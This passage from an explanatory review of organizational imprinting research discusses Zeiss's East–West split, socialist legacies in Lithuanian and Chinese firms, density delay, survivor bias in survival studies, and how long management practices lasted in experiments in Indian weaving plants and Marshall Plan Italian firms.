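Kogut and Zander found that after four decades apart, the two firms still had similar technical capabilities but had come to deal with customers and markets very differently. The Jena firm also had to make many things its western counterpart could buy, and the East German state pushed it into microelectronics. In 1988 its director presented the country's leader, Erich Honecker, with a sample of a one-megabit memory chip, years after foreign competitors had made theirs.

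The continuity in optics arose because a government that nationalizes a factory still needs the existing engineers to run it. The people who directed research at Jena in the 1950s and 1960s had started their careers before the war, some of them before 1933. They brought professional standards that did not come from socialism, and they then trained the next generation.

Neither Zeiss firm chose its side of the border, so the usual concern that different firms pick different environments does not apply. The two firms show that a technical tradition can survive forty years under a hostile economic system. They cannot show how often this happens, or even that the tradition came from Zeiss. Both firms worked with the same physics, competed in some of the same export markets and could read each other's patents, so perhaps any two good optical firms would have looked alike. Comparing them with Leitz,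 the West German maker of Leica cameras and of microscopes, would help settle this, because Leitz had its own founders and history. If Oberkochen's inventions were more like Leitz's than like Jena's, the common past of the Zeiss firms would look less important.

German reunification gave researchers little chance to see whether Zeiss in Jena and other East German firms would have kept their socialist ways if left alone, because new owners took over. East Germany adopted the West German currency in July 1990 and the West German legal system in October. In 1991 the western Zeiss took over the core of the Jena optical business, and much of the rest became a separate company, Jenoptik. Across East Germany, many state firms closed, and most of the large ones ended up as unrelated small and medium-sized companies.

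### Firms founded under socialist rule

In Lithuania more of the old firms stayed in one piece. The country was part of the Soviet Union from 1940 to 1990, when the state set firms' output, bought what they made and put little value on cost or quality. Kriauciunas and Kale took newspaper lists of the country's largest companies and surveyed the 195 that had opened by 1986. The survey ran in 2000 and 2001, and 67 firms answered. Ten of these had existed before 1940, but the researchers kept them in the sample because they reasoned that nationalization had imprinted them again.

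Managers described the first change their firm had made after 1990 in each of six areas: quality control, training, wages, marketing, technology, and products or services. They rated how well the new arrangement served five goals suited to a market economy, such as satisfying customers, for a total of up to 25 points. They also rated their reasons for the change, from which Kriauciunas and Kale inferred the firm's imprint. A firm had a high "socialist market" imprint if quality, productivity and cost had mattered little to it, and a high "socialist institutional" imprint if it had acted to meet legal requirements, suit its management structure or satisfy employees and unions.

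The average change scored about 16 points. Each extra point of market imprint, on a five-point scale, went with a score about 1.8 points lower, while the institutional imprint made no clear difference. Help from Western Europe or North America seemed to weaken the market imprint. The paper's estimates imply that an extra point of market imprint went with a score about 2.0 points lower when a firm relied on its own knowledge or on help from other formerly socialist countries, but only about 0.6 points lower when it had a contract with a Western firm. Changes to wages and training succeeded least.

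These findings rest on weak measures, so they are weaker evidence of a socialist legacy than they seem. A manager who says he changed his marketing to improve quality and cut costs is more likely to report that it improved the firm's competitive position, whatever happened in 1975. The apparent legacy may be the ordinary link between aiming at something and achieving it. The treatment of missing answers may also have exaggerated the link between the market imprint and low success. When a manager skipped some items in a group, the researchers entered the lowest rating for them, which would lower the success score and, because they reversed the market scale, raise the market imprint. If the two imprint measures captured the same Soviet past, firms that scored high on one should tend to score high on the other, but the correlation between them was −0.46.

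The institutional measure also makes it hard to separate imprinting from compliance. A firm that rewrote its wage system in 1994 "to meet domestic legal requirements" was obeying the law of 1994. Kriauciunas and Kale themselves suggest that Lithuania's institutions changed more slowly than its markets, so firms lost little by keeping old ways of dealing with staff. If so, conditions had not yet changed for this part of the firm, and it offers no test of imprinting.

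Every firm Kriauciunas and Kale surveyed had been founded or nationalized under socialism, so they could not compare these firms with ones founded in a market economy. They leave that comparison to future research. *Lietuvos įmonių persiorientavimas iš socialistinės rinkos sistemos į laisvos rinkos sistemą*, a Lithuanian-language study of how firms reoriented from the socialist market to the free market, compared old firms with new ones and found little difference in their market orientation. It suggests that firms that failed to adjust may already have gone bankrupt by 1999, when the research began.

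Old and new firms might also look alike because the founders of the new ones grew up under the old system. *Unearthing the legacy*, an interview study, looks for traces of Soviet rule in Lithuanian nongovernmental organizations. The Soviet regime had no such organizations, so any Soviet habits in them must have come from the people who set them up. Comparing firms by founding date would miss this kind of imprint because both groups would have it.

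Some of the difference between East and West also lies outside firms. *Socialist Legacy, Cooperation, and Innovation* examined patenting in European regions and attributed about 70 percent of socialism's effect on innovation to the quality of government and, to a lesser extent, trust between people. These are effects of the past, but they are also present conditions. A firm that avoids joint research because the courts are unreliable may be responding to today's courts, and it might cooperate readily if it moved to Denmark.

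Shinkle and Kriauciunas (2012), in *The impact of current and founding institutions on strength of competitive aspirations*, studied how both sets of institutions affected how strongly firms in Central Europe aspired to compete. They found that the institutions under which a firm was founded limited its adaptation to the current ones. This is more believable than the view that firms stayed socialist permanently or the view that they started afresh. It also matches the other evidence, which shows that the old system slowed some firms down, mostly in how they treated customers and staff and less in their technology.

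### When the state changes its rules but stays

Like the Lithuanian firms, many Chinese firms began under central planning, before the government started to introduce markets at the end of the 1970s. Marquis describes two relevant studies in *Theorizing Historical Processes*, an essay on how the past affects Chinese management. Mia Raynard, Michael Lounsbury and Royston Greenwood (2013) argued that many Chinese firms have a socialist imprint that emphasizes devotion to the country and leads them to give more of their profits to society. Wei Zhao and Xueguang Zhou (2004) found that organizations founded between 1949 and 1979 promoted people by different rules from those founded between 1980 and 1994.

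Marquis presents the promotion finding as an example of a cohort effect, which is the safer label because older organizations are also more likely to be state-owned.

China is a poor place to test for imprints because the Communist Party still governs, and the state still owns many of the oldest firms and influences who runs them. A manager who gives generously to a flood relief fund may have absorbed values the firm has kept since 1955, or she may expect the officials who decide her next post to notice. Large private firms also have reason to please these officials. To tell the two motives apart, researchers would need to find older firms that the state has sold completely, and compare their donations and promotions with those of private firms of similar size and similar dependence on the government.

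## Do founding conditions decide which firms survive, and can survival be mistaken for persistence?

The old Chinese and Lithuanian firms that researchers study today are the ones that stayed open. Many firms founded in the same years have closed, and founding conditions may have helped determine which ones. If so, founding conditions have lasting effects that researchers will miss if they survey only surviving firms. The closures may also make the survivors appear to keep their original structures more than firms in general do.

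### Why young firms close more often

Stinchcombe applied the liability of newness mainly to new kinds of organization, but later researchers have extended it to young organizations of every kind. As Singh and Lumsden summarize his reasons, people in a new organization have to spend time and effort learning their roles and how to work together, and the organization has to win customers from rivals those customers already know. In the invented insurer's first year, a clerk may not know whether the assessment or payment department should answer a customer who disputes a sum, whereas an older company has settled thousands of such disputes.

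In some studies, a firm's risk of closing is low at first, rises for a while and then declines with age. *Unpacking the Liability of Aging* (Ruef, 2002) explains that the usual account of this "liability of adolescence" is that a firm starts with a stock of money and goodwill and is in most danger when these run out. An insurer with enough capital for three years is unlikely to close in its first. Ruef argues that some of the unmeasured differences between firms that can look like effects of age, such as how much money the founders could raise, date from the founding.

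### Firms that open in crowded markets

In "Density Delay in the Evolution of Organizational Populations" (1989), Glenn Carroll and Michael Hannan proposed that a firm founded in a crowded market has a higher risk of closing throughout its life. They were trying to fix an earlier model in which a firm's risk depended only on current density, the number of organizations in the population now.

In that model, when only a few firms of a kind exist, each new one makes the kind more familiar to customers, banks and regulators, which helps all the firms. But competition grows faster than the number of firms, since ten firms form 45 possible pairs of rivals and a hundred form 4,950. The risk of closing should therefore fall as the number of firms starts to grow, then rise as it keeps growing.

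Carroll (1996) explains in *Long-Term Evolutionary Change in Organizational Populations* that simulations of this model reproduce an industry's growth up to its peak but not the collapse that often follows. The United States had almost 350 car producers around 1910 and fewer than 50 in 1945. If firms that open near the peak are permanently weaker, many will close after it, which might account for the collapse.

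Let *h* be the probability that a firm which has survived so far closes this year, *N* the density now and *F* the density when the firm opened. One common way to write the model is:

log *h* = λₐ + θ₁*N* + θ₂*N*² + δ*F*

The term λₐ sets the basic risk at age *a*. If θ₁ is negative and θ₂ positive, risk first falls and then rises with current density. Carroll and Hannan added δ. If it is positive, then of two firms of the same age now facing the same number of rivals, the one that opened in a more crowded market is more likely to close. Suppose δ is 0.002 (an invented figure), and one firm opened among 100 rivals and the other among 300. The second firm's risk is e^(0.002 × 200), or 1.49, times the first's. If the first has a 10 percent chance of closing each year, the second has a 14.9 percent chance. After ten years, about 35 percent of firms like the first would still be open, but only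 20 percent of firms like the second.

Because δ does not change with age, this equation assumes that the handicap lasts for life. It does not test whether it does.

Carroll and Hannan suggested two reasons for the handicap. In a crowded market, new firms are short of resources and cannot spare the time to develop good routines. An insurer that opens among 300 others may have to hire inexperienced clerks and never train them properly. New firms may also end up at the edges of the market and commit themselves to staying there. If the only customers left are owners of fishing boats, the insurer will learn to insure little else. This second reason is close to imprinting, because the firm keeps a specialty it took on when it opened.

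The 1989 paper used data on American labor unions and breweries and on newspapers in Argentina, Ireland and San Francisco, according to *Relationship between legitimation, competition and organizational death* (Núñez Nickel and Moyano Fuentes, 2004). In 1996 Carroll reported that many studies had found the predicted effect, and that it might be the most robust part of the whole model. But he conceded that it was rarely strong enough to produce declines as steep as the car makers', so something else probably caused most of them.

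*The consequents of organizer ecologies*, a paper that tries to rescue the theory, acknowledges that a growing number of studies have since failed to support it. Oertel (2014), in *Density imprints and organisations' survival chances*, lists four that found no effect and two in which firms that opened in crowded markets survived better. His own study followed firms that opened in parts of the East German state of Thuringia between 1990 and 2005. Opening in a crowded market lowered their chances of survival, but less so in insurance and real estate, where the market forms of business were new to East Germans, than in hotels and transport. Oertel's explanation is that crowding also helps somewhat in an unfamiliar business, because each firm adds to what everyone knows about how to run one.

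Counting competitors may also be too crude a measure of competition. *Imprinting and Inertia* (2015), a study of motorcycle makers, predicted that older rivals put more pressure on a new firm than younger ones do, and that rivals facing several generations of newcomers at once put less pressure on each. These predictions held in Germany, Britain and the United States but not in Australia. Where they held, the effects were larger than the effect of the number of competitors alone.

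### Survivors of a hard start

A hard start might also leave behind firms that are less likely to fail. Swaminathan (1996), in *Environmental conditions at founding and organizational mortality*, studied breweries and Argentine newspapers and called this a trial by fire. Organizations that opened in adverse conditions closed at higher rates at first, but beyond a certain age the survivors closed at lower rates than organizations that had started in easier conditions.

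This can happen without any firm becoming tougher. Suppose that 200 firms open in an easy year and 200 in a hard one, and that half of each group are sturdy and half frail. In an ordinary year, including the easy one, 5 percent of sturdy firms and 20 percent of frail firms close, so 95 sturdy and 80 frail firms remain from the easy-year group. In the hard year, 10 percent of the sturdy firms and 80 percent of the frail ones close, leaving 90 sturdy and 20 frail.

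The next year, conditions are ordinary for both groups. The group that started in the easy year loses 11.9 percent of its firms, and the group that started in the hard year loses only 7.7 percent, because nearly all its frail firms have already failed. A researcher who looked only at the second year might conclude that hardship had made firms stronger, although it had helped none of them.

Swaminathan drew on both this kind of sorting and organizations' ability to learn from the failures around them. The two can be told apart in principle. If only sorting is at work, the group that had the hard start will always have fewer survivors in total than the other group, even while it is losing firms more slowly. If learning matters enough, that group could eventually have more. This test only works if the same sorts of people start firms in good and bad years, which is doubtful because a bad year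 may put off all but the most confident or the most desperate.

Carroll and Hannan could be right about individual firms even where Swaminathan is right about groups of firms. Starting in a crowded market might harm every firm for life and also eliminate the weakest so quickly that the survivors look healthy. To detect both effects, researchers need models that allow the influence of founding conditions to change as firms age.

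### How long the effects lasted in Portugal

*Founding Conditions and the Survival of New Firms* (Geroski, Mata and Portugal, 2007), a working paper that became a journal article in 2010, tracked 118,114 firms that opened in Portugal between 1983 and 1993. The economists used the Ministry of Employment's survey of every firm in the country with paid employees, and noted when each new firm stopped reporting. About a third closed in their second or third year, and only a third were still active after nine years.

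For each firm they recorded the number of employees, the share with college degrees, how far a few large firms dominated its industry (concentration), the rate at which new firms entered the industry, and national economic growth. They used each measure's value at founding and its change since then. Their main equation multiplies the effect of each founding value by a fraction φ for every year that passes. If φ is 1, the effect never fades, and if φ is 0, it is gone after the first year.

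All five founding conditions helped predict closure. The effect of concentration halved before the second year, the effect of college graduates before the tenth, economic growth before the fifteenth, and size before the twenty-first. The effect of a high entry rate did not fade. Firms that opened alongside many others kept closing at higher rates, which fits Carroll and Hannan's argument. The researchers observed no firms older than about ten years, so they extrapolated the longer figures.

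These durations can also mislead about imprinting, because the equation separates founding conditions from later changes. Suppose only present size matters and a firm has grown from 10 employees to 15. The equation includes the 10 at founding and the 5 added since, and gives both the same weight, so the original 10 will seem to have an effect that never fades. To find the separate effect of founding, we have to subtract the effect of present conditions.

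Geroski and colleagues estimated that an extra percentage point of economic growth in the founding year lowered a firm's risk of closing by about 2 percent, and that an extra point in the current year did the same. About half of the combined effect at founding therefore comes from current growth. The combined effect halves by around the fifteenth year, when the separate effect of opening in a boom has disappeared. On these figures, that separate effect would have lost roughly three-quarters of its strength by the tenth year, though the estimate of how fast it fades is imprecise.

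Firms that started with a higher share of college graduates closed less often, and this result holds up better because hiring more graduates later made almost no difference. The researchers suggest that a firm's first employees shape its rules and routines, which change more slowly than its staff. But a high share of graduates in the first year may also reflect an able founder with good contacts, who would have done well whatever routines the firm adopted.

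Their main equation also cannot detect a full trial by fire, because an effect that shrinks toward zero never changes sign. When they instead let each effect change by the same amount every year, the advantage of opening in a concentrated industry became a disadvantage before the fourth year. Firms that had started among many competitors were then more likely to survive, much as Swaminathan would expect. An effect that changes in a straight line must cross zero eventually, but this one did so well within the ten years of data.

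So founding conditions seem to affect which firms survive for at least several years. However, these studies record whether firms closed, not whether their structures changed. The boat insurer may close in its eighth year because it still insures only boats, or because it tried to insure cars and did it badly. The founding trait persisted only in the first case, but the studies would count both closures the same way.

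### When survivors look unchanged

Suppose 100 firms open with the same structure. Over the next ten years, 50 change it and 50 keep it. Of the firms that change, 40 percent survive, compared with 80 percent of those that don't. A researcher who surveys the surviving firms at the end of the decade finds 20 that changed and 40 that didn't. She reports that 67 percent of firms kept their founding structure, although only half of the original 100 did.

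The size of this survivor bias depends on how much the two survival rates differ:

odds that a survivor is unchanged = odds that any firm is unchanged × (survival rate of unchanged firms ÷ survival rate of changed firms)

Here the odds among all firms are 1 to 1 and the second term is 0.8 ÷ 0.4, so the odds among survivors are 2 to 1. If 70 percent of the changed firms had survived, the researcher would have found 53 percent of survivors unchanged, which is close to the true 50 percent. The bias grows with the danger of changing the core, so if Hannan and Freeman are right that such change is dangerous, studies of survivors will exaggerate how common inertia is.

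The bias can also grow over time through differences in survival alone. Suppose the same survival rates apply for a second decade and no firm changes its structure. Of the 40 unchanged firms, 32 will survive, and of the 20 changed firms, only 8 will. The share of surviving firms with their founding structure will have risen to 80 percent, which makes older firms look more resistant to change.

Closures can also hide persistence. If most firms that kept the habits of central planning had gone bankrupt by 1999, as suspected in the Lithuanian study of old and new firms, the surviving old firms would look well adapted to the market. If the two survival rates in the example were swapped, only a third of the survivors would be unchanged.

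According to the Strategic Management Society's *Why do so many businesses fail?*, only a quarter of new American businesses last 15 years, so a survey of 15-year-old firms leaves out the other three quarters. The Silicon Valley study had a milder form of this problem because its list omitted firms that had closed by 1994. If changing the founder's blueprint made closure more likely, as the researchers later found, the true share of start-ups that kept their blueprints was below the reported 56 percent.

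Among old firms in the industry, 67 percent have the original structure. Selection produces real continuity in an industry, and it may be part of the reason Stinchcombe's industries still resembled their founding eras. But 67 percent overstates the chance that a new firm will keep its structure, which is about half.

### Age, date and slow change

Including the closed firms does not solve the age-period-cohort problem, which is that a firm's age, the current year and its founding year overlap. Researchers usually get around this by replacing the founding year with a measurable feature of that year. Density is useful because it rises and falls, so it does not move in step with the calendar.

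This approach assumes that the measured feature is what mattered about the founding year. Car makers that opened around 1910, when the industry was most crowded, were still young when Ford introduced the moving assembly line in 1913. They may have closed because they could not match Ford's costs, rather than because they had opened in a crowded industry. A large sample of firms helps less when it covers few founding years. Geroski and colleagues had over 118,000 firms, but they had to leave out those that opened in 1990, so their evidence on growth in the founding year comes from only ten different years.

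*Paradise Lost?*, a study of American communes from 1609 to 1965, distinguished the age of a commune from the age of its design. A commune that opened in 1840 on a plan from the 1780s was a new organization with an old design. The study found strong evidence that a commune's own age affected its risk of closing, and weaker evidence that old designs became obsolete.

Ruef contrasts obsolescence, in which the world changes and the firm does not, with senescence, in which a firm accumulates rules and entrenched leaders. If the environment never changed, senescence would still raise the risk of closing, but obsolescence would not. The distinction matters for imprinting because only obsolescence depends on a mismatch between the founding design and later conditions. The communes provide less evidence for obsolescence than for senescence.

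Conditions may also change too little after founding to show whether a firm's traits come from its founding environment or its present one. Suppose a clothing factory opens in 1960 in a region with low wages, so it hires many sewers and buys few machines. In 2000 it still has many sewers, but wages in the region are still low and sewers are still cheaper than machines. Geroski and colleagues warn that researchers who leave out current conditions in such a case will attribute their effect to founding conditions.

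Adding current conditions to the equation helps only if researchers measure them well. If they use the region's average wage when the factory competes for workers in one poor town, they will miss how low local wages are. The 1960 wage may then act as a proxy for the current local wage, because towns that were poor then are often poor now, and the equation will show a founding effect that does not exist. Researchers can check for this by looking at factories that opened recently in the same town. If those also have many sewing workers, current wages are probably enough to explain why the old factory does, unless the new owners copied it.

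### Which studies can tell the difference

No single design deals with all three problems.

| Design | Does it avoid survivor bias? | Does it separate founding date from age? | Does it separate founding from present conditions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel that includes closed firms | Yes, if it also records structure | Partly | Only if it measures present conditions well |
| Comparison of states with different founding rules | Not by itself | Yes, for firms of the same age | Yes, once the rules become the same |
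| Natural experiment | Not by itself | Yes, if the event divides firms of the same age | Yes, if conditions later converge |
| Random assignment at the founding | Only if researchers follow firms that close | Yes | Yes, once all the firms face the same conditions |

Research on survival often uses panels that include closed firms. Núñez Nickel and Moyano Fuentes counted 71 tests of how density affects closure, most of them on one population over many years. Carroll insists on following an industry from its beginning and including every entrant, however small. His group found 2,149 American car producers between 1885 and 1981, as well as more than 3,000 failed attempts to start making cars. Excluding firms that made fewer than ten cars a year would have left out the early operations of Buick and Packard.

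But historical records that cover thousands of dead firms rarely include how those firms organized their work. Researchers with data on structure, such as those who surveyed sheltered workshops, Lithuanian factories and the finance departments of American cities, mostly had to rely on organizations that were still open. Few studies have data on both structure and failed firms. Kelly and Amburgey's study of airlines is one, because the carriers had to file regular reports until they closed, but those reports covered what the airlines carried and owned, not how they managed people.

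The other designs are rarer. The banking study compared states with different founding rules, and the division of Zeiss is the best-known natural experiment. Researchers could not randomly assign founding conditions in the studies of banks, Silicon Valley firms or Eastern European factories. Randomized trials on firms have been run since, but few of those trials have tested for imprints.

Random assignment does not remove survivor bias. Suppose researchers persuade 50 of 100 new firms, chosen at random, to adopt a formal structure, and return ten years later. If formal structure helped the weaker firms stay open, the survivors in that group will include weak firms that would have closed without it, so the two groups of survivors are no longer comparable. The researchers would have to record each firm's structure every year, including its last, and report how many of the original 50 still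 had the formal structure when they closed.

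## How long do founding traits last, and what removes them?

A yearly record of each firm's structure would show how a founding trait changed, as well as whether it lasted. Marquis and Tilcsik wrote in their 2013 review that imprints can fade and that new ones can form on top of old ones. In a later review, "What's Past Is Prologue" (2015), Zeki Simsek, Brian Fox and Ciaran Heavey wrote that an imprint may persist, fade, grow stronger or change into something with a different effect.

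Any of these could happen to the insurer that opened in 1925 with separate departments for assessment and payment. It might still run both departments in 2005 as it did at the start. Its clerks might begin to pay small claims without an assessment, then medium ones, until the assessors handle only a few disputes a year. It might copy the arrangement into every new line of business, such as motor and travel insurance. Or the database might make the separation unnecessary for moving files, and the auditors might then point out that a clerk who cannot both approve and pay a claim will find it harder to steal. The board would then keep the two departments to prevent theft, which was not the founders' reason for separating them.

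The unchanged insurer and the one that now uses its departments to prevent fraud would look the same on an organization chart, but the founding no longer explains why the second one keeps its structure.

How much an imprint has faded also depends on whether the firm is compared with its own past or with other firms. If all insurers have gradually merged their departments, an old insurer may have lost half its founding structure and still differ from younger ones as much as it ever did.

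### Keeping a trait for a new purpose

*Imprinting beyond the founding phase* (De Cuyper, Clarysse and Phillips, 2020) gives the best account of a trait that changed its function. It follows a social venture, a business with a social aim, whose founders left soon after starting it, so whatever lasted could not depend on their being in charge.

At first the ordinary members kept the founders' imprint alive, a process De Cuyper and colleagues call imprint reinforcement. The new leaders then re-imprinted the venture through two processes, imprint reforming and imprint coupling, in which they won acceptance for changes by relating them to the original imprint. This produced what the researchers call a sedimented imprint, in which newer layers lie over the first one. The first imprint stayed, but its function and the way it showed changed.

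The founders of a hypothetical bakery that employs former prisoners believe in second chances, so they keep every employee as long as he wants to stay. After they leave, the bakers still tell each recruit that the bakery exists to give people a second chance. A new chief executive needs room for more recruits, so she says that a real second chance means a job elsewhere and limits each stay to a year. Everyone still believes in second chances, but the belief now justifies ending the jobs it used to protect.

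If a value can justify both keeping employees and letting them go, it is hard to tell when a firm has lost it. The chief executive may have wanted higher turnover and used the value to make it sound respectable. Observers could guard against this by writing down in advance which decisions the founders' value should rule out, then checking whether the venture ever makes them. Archives can also help. *Mechanisms of organizational imprinting*, a study of Carl Zeiss's archives covering 1846 to 1990, identifies imprints in the firm's structure, its employees' behavior and its products. It is easier to check whether a department for calculating lenses exists than whether a firm still believes in second chances, because that belief can justify many different decisions.

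### Redefined jobs, new staff and contrary experience

Some traits last because they are attached to a job title that nobody has reason to review. James Baron and Andrew Newman examined one such trait in "For What It's Worth" (1990), a study of pay in the California state civil service, where the state set a rate for each job. Jobs held mostly by women or nonwhite employees had lower rates than comparable jobs, and the penalty was larger in older jobs.

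We would expect this if officials set low pay for "women's work" decades ago and later officials adjusted the old rate instead of asking what the work was worth. When officials redefine a job, for example by combining typing and record keeping into a new post with computer duties, they have to set its pay again under current law. But officials may also choose to redefine the jobs whose pay already looks indefensible, in which case the pay changes because of pressure for fairness rather than because the job was redefined. Jobs that officials rewrote for unrelated reasons, such as a new computer system, would be a better test.

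New staff can remove a trait that the existing staff would have kept. In "From Ritual to Reality" (2010), Tilcsik followed a government agency in a post-communist country whose founding officials preferred to allocate money at their own discretion. Under outside pressure, the agency adopted formal budgeting rules on paper, but the officials went on deciding much as before. They hired people trained in the new methods to produce the paperwork. These newcomers believed in the rules, and as they gained numbers and influence, the agency began to follow the rules in practice.

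The officials thus undermined their old habit by hiring specialists to protect it. In the earlier model of staff turnover, newcomers learn a practice from the people around them, but these newcomers arrived with a rival practice and the skill to carry it out. A single agency cannot show how much the specialists mattered by themselves, because the founding officials were also getting older and it was becoming clearer each year that the old system would not return. The specialists would look less important if other agencies under the same pressure came to follow the rules without hiring any.

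An imprint can also fade while people stay in their jobs. In "Waking from Mao's Dream" (2020), Christopher Marquis and Kunyuan Qiao studied Chinese entrepreneurs who had absorbed communist ideology before they started their businesses. The ideology presented foreign capitalism as an enemy, and these entrepreneurs took their ventures abroad less than others did. The effect was weaker among those who later encountered information that contradicted the ideology.

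This fits the Lithuanian finding that socialist habits did less harm in firms with Western contracts. Both findings are hard to interpret because people partly choose their experiences. An entrepreneur who already doubts what she learned about foreign capitalism is more likely to seek out exporters and listen to them, so her doubts may have weakened the imprint before the exporters did. A change of mind also may not change the firm, since an entrepreneur who no longer distrusts foreigners may still have a sales department that speaks only Chinese.

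### An experiment in Indian weaving plants

The strongest causal evidence on how long practices last comes from outside the research on imprinting and concerns existing firms, not foundings. *Do Management Interventions Last?* (Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues, 2020) follows up on a randomized experiment with 17 family-owned weaving firms near Mumbai, nine years after it began in 2008. The firms had been operating for 20 years on average and had about 270 employees each.

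Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues (2018) describe the design in a longer working paper with the same title. Consultants from an international firm listed 38 practices standard in American, European and Japanese factories, such as recording why machines stop and holding daily meetings about quality. They spent a month at each of 20 plants diagnosing problems and recommending changes. At 14 of the plants, belonging to 11 firms chosen at random, they then stayed four more months to help managers carry out the recommendations. The other six plants, the control group, got only the diagnosis.

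The plants that received the full help used 25 percent of the practices before the experiment, 60 percent by 2011 and 46 percent in January 2017. The control plants used 28 percent, 40 percent and 32 percent at the same times. The fully treated plants had therefore lost 14 of the 35 percentage points they gained, or 40 percent of the gain, and the control plants had lost about two-thirds of their 12-point gain.

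Bloom and colleagues also say that the treated plants dropped about half of the practices they had adopted. The 40 percent figure is probably lower because the plants also took up a few practices after 2011. They dropped 16.7 points' worth, which is 48 percent of the 35-point gain, and added 2.6, for a net loss of 14 points, or 40 percent.

These losses were smaller than the consultants and economists had expected. Before the return visit, each of them wrote down a forecast, and on average they predicted that the treated plants would be using 40 percent of the practices. At a consulting firm where two of the economists had once worked, people generally thought such improvements lasted about three years.

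Bloom and colleagues calculate that the treated plants lost about 6 percent of their gain a year and the control plants 13 percent, based on eight years between the two measurements. But the earlier data collection ended in November 2011, about five years before the return visit. Over five years, the same losses come to roughly 9 percent and 19 percent a year.

Neither set of rates should be used for forecasting, because both assume that plants lose practices steadily. If the treated plants keep losing them at the same pace, the 21 points they had left in 2017 will shrink to about 13 after another five years. If they had already dropped everything that did not suit them, the 21 points will stay. Two measurements after the experiment are not enough to tell whether practices fade away or settle at a lower level.

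The treated plants look better when compared with other firms than with their own past. Bloom and colleagues' main estimate puts them 20.6 points ahead of the control plants in 2011 and 19.7 points ahead in 2017, so in that estimate the effect of the extra four months had hardly faded. In the plain averages, however, the gap narrowed from 20 points to 14. The later comparison includes only 17 plants, so either result could be close to the truth.

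Closures should not have distorted these figures much. Three of the 14 treated plants had closed by 2017. One belonged to a firm that shut after its owner died without a male heir, and the firms that owned the other two had moved the looms to a sister plant. None of the three seems to have closed because of how it was managed.

### What the plants kept

The plants did not drop practices at random. The table shows some of the practices they adopted after 2008 and how many plants had dropped each one by 2017.

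| Practice | Plants that took it up | Plants that later dropped it |
|---|---|---|
| Displaying written procedures for weaving and related steps | 7 | 7 |
| Displaying standard procedures for quality supervisors | 11 | 10 |
| Updating efficiency charts every day | 11 | 7 |
| Meeting daily about defects | 13 | 7 |
| Analyzing defects and planning a response | 14 | 7 |
| Meeting daily about efficiency with the production team | 19 | 3 |
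| Monitoring the reasons for machine stoppages daily | 13 | 1 |
| Displaying managers' roles and responsibilities | 9 | 0 |
| Maintaining machines before they break down | 10 | 0 |
| Recording defects by type | 20 | 0 |

Plants tended to keep practices whose benefit was quick and easy to see. A stopped loom visibly halts production, so managers kept asking why looms had stopped. A defect may lose the firm a customer months later, and skipping a meeting about defects has no visible consequence that day. Effort alone does not explain the pattern, because daily meetings about efficiency lasted while daily meetings about defects often did not.

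In 2008 nearly all the plants recorded quality defects, but few reviewed the records daily and none had a standard way of acting on them. Nine years later, all 20 plants that had begun to record defects by type still did so, but half of those that had begun to analyze the records and plan a response had stopped. The plants had kept the better records but partly returned to their old habit of not acting on them. That habit may be the oldest trait in the experiment, though nobody knows whether it dates from the firms' founding.

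### Why the plants dropped the rest

Directors and plant managers gave the reasons each practice was dropped. In the plants that received the full help, a new plant manager accounted for 59 percent of the dropped practices. Another 23 percent were dropped because directors had less time for the plant, often due to other family businesses, and 17 percent because the practice was judged not worth the trouble. In the control plants, half of the dropped practices ended because managers decided they were not worth it, and about a sixth because the manager had changed.

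Treated plants that changed managers lost more practices than those that did not. This supports the explanation that practices were lost when managers left, even though a director who neglected them might prefer to blame a departed manager. In the control plants, a new manager made no clear difference, perhaps because the old one had fewer new practices to take with him. Bloom and colleagues suggest that the treated plants' improvements were too recent to have become norms. They also cite Roland Fryer's research on American schools, where the gains from a management program shrank mainly because principals left.

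Practices that many plants had already used in 2008 were more likely to last than unusual ones. This fits DiMaggio and Powell's argument that organizations face pressure to resemble others in their field. A new manager from another mill will expect machine maintenance because he did it there, but he may never have seen a chart of efficiency by weaver. The common practices could also have lasted because they were more useful, since mills had had years to discover which practices were profitable.

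Dropping practices in one plant did not remove them from the firm. Executives of the treated firms copied practices to their other plants, which the consultants had never advised, so a practice could survive a change of manager in one plant. By 2017 these other plants used 47 percent of the 38 practices, slightly more than the plants where the consultants had worked.

Some effects of the experiment even grew. By 2017 the treated firms' looms per employee had risen 51 percent relative to the control firms, and the treated firms had taken up more marketing practices, which the consultants had not taught. Directors told the researchers that they were trying to manage more systematically in general. So a general approach to running the firm may have spread while the specific practices partly faded, and a study that tracked only the 38 practices would have missed that spread. However, the loom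 figures come from 17 firms, and the researchers lacked the financial data to measure productivity directly.

### Italian managers in American factories

Giorcelli (2019), in *The Long-Term Effects of Management and Technology Transfers*, studied a program in which practices lasted much better. In the 1950s, as part of the Marshall Plan, the United States took Italian managers to visit American firms and helped Italian companies obtain American machines. Small and medium-sized manufacturers in five regions could apply. In 1952, after firms applied, the United States unexpectedly cut the budget, and only those in five smaller provinces, one in each region, took part. Giorcelli compared the participating firms with firms that had applied for the same help but lost it because of their location.

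More than 90 percent of the firms that sent managers adopted the American practices within three years and were still using them 15 years later, according to the researcher's own summary in Microeconomic Insights, *How management practices drive firms' performance in the long run*. These firms maintained machines regularly, tracked sales and orders, ran training classes and invested in market research. Their productivity was 15 percent higher than that of the comparison firms after one year and 49 percent higher after 15 years. Firms that received only machines also improved, but their advantage stopped growing after about ten years.

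The figure for lasting use probably leaves out firms that closed. After 15 years, 90 percent of the firms that sent managers were still open, against 68 percent of the comparison firms. Even if every firm that sent managers and later closed had dropped the practices first, about 81 percent of the original group would still have kept them, a far higher share than in the Indian plants.

The chosen provinces might have prospered for other reasons, which would make the trips look more useful than they were. To check this, Giorcelli (2016), an earlier version of the paper, compares non-applicant firms in the chosen and excluded provinces. The two groups did not differ significantly in survival, size or productivity, so the trips are a more likely explanation for the gains than the local economy.

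The practices may have lasted much longer in Italy than in India because the managers who learned them stayed at their firms. Giorcelli found that 88 percent of the managers who visited America were still at the same firms 15 years later, whereas in India practices disappeared mainly because the people who had learned them left. The training classes may also have helped, by teaching employees who had never been to America.

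But the two groups also differed in how they came to adopt the practices. The Italian managers had applied for the program and saw the methods working in American factories. Many of the Indian directors were skeptical at first, and the consultants had to win them over with small trials. The researchers in India also checked 38 specific practices, plant by plant. A firm can more easily satisfy a broad description such as regular maintenance, so some of the gap between the countries may come from how the practices were measured.

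The practices did not spread much to other firms in either country. Giorcelli suggests that Italian competitors may not have known about them, may have credited the successful firms' results to something else, or may not have known how to copy the practices without American instructors. Because managers rarely changed employer, the practices lasted in the firms that had them but were less likely to reach others. This helps explain how firms in one industry can keep differing for 15 years, even when some could gain by copying another firm.

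### How far the experiments apply to foundings

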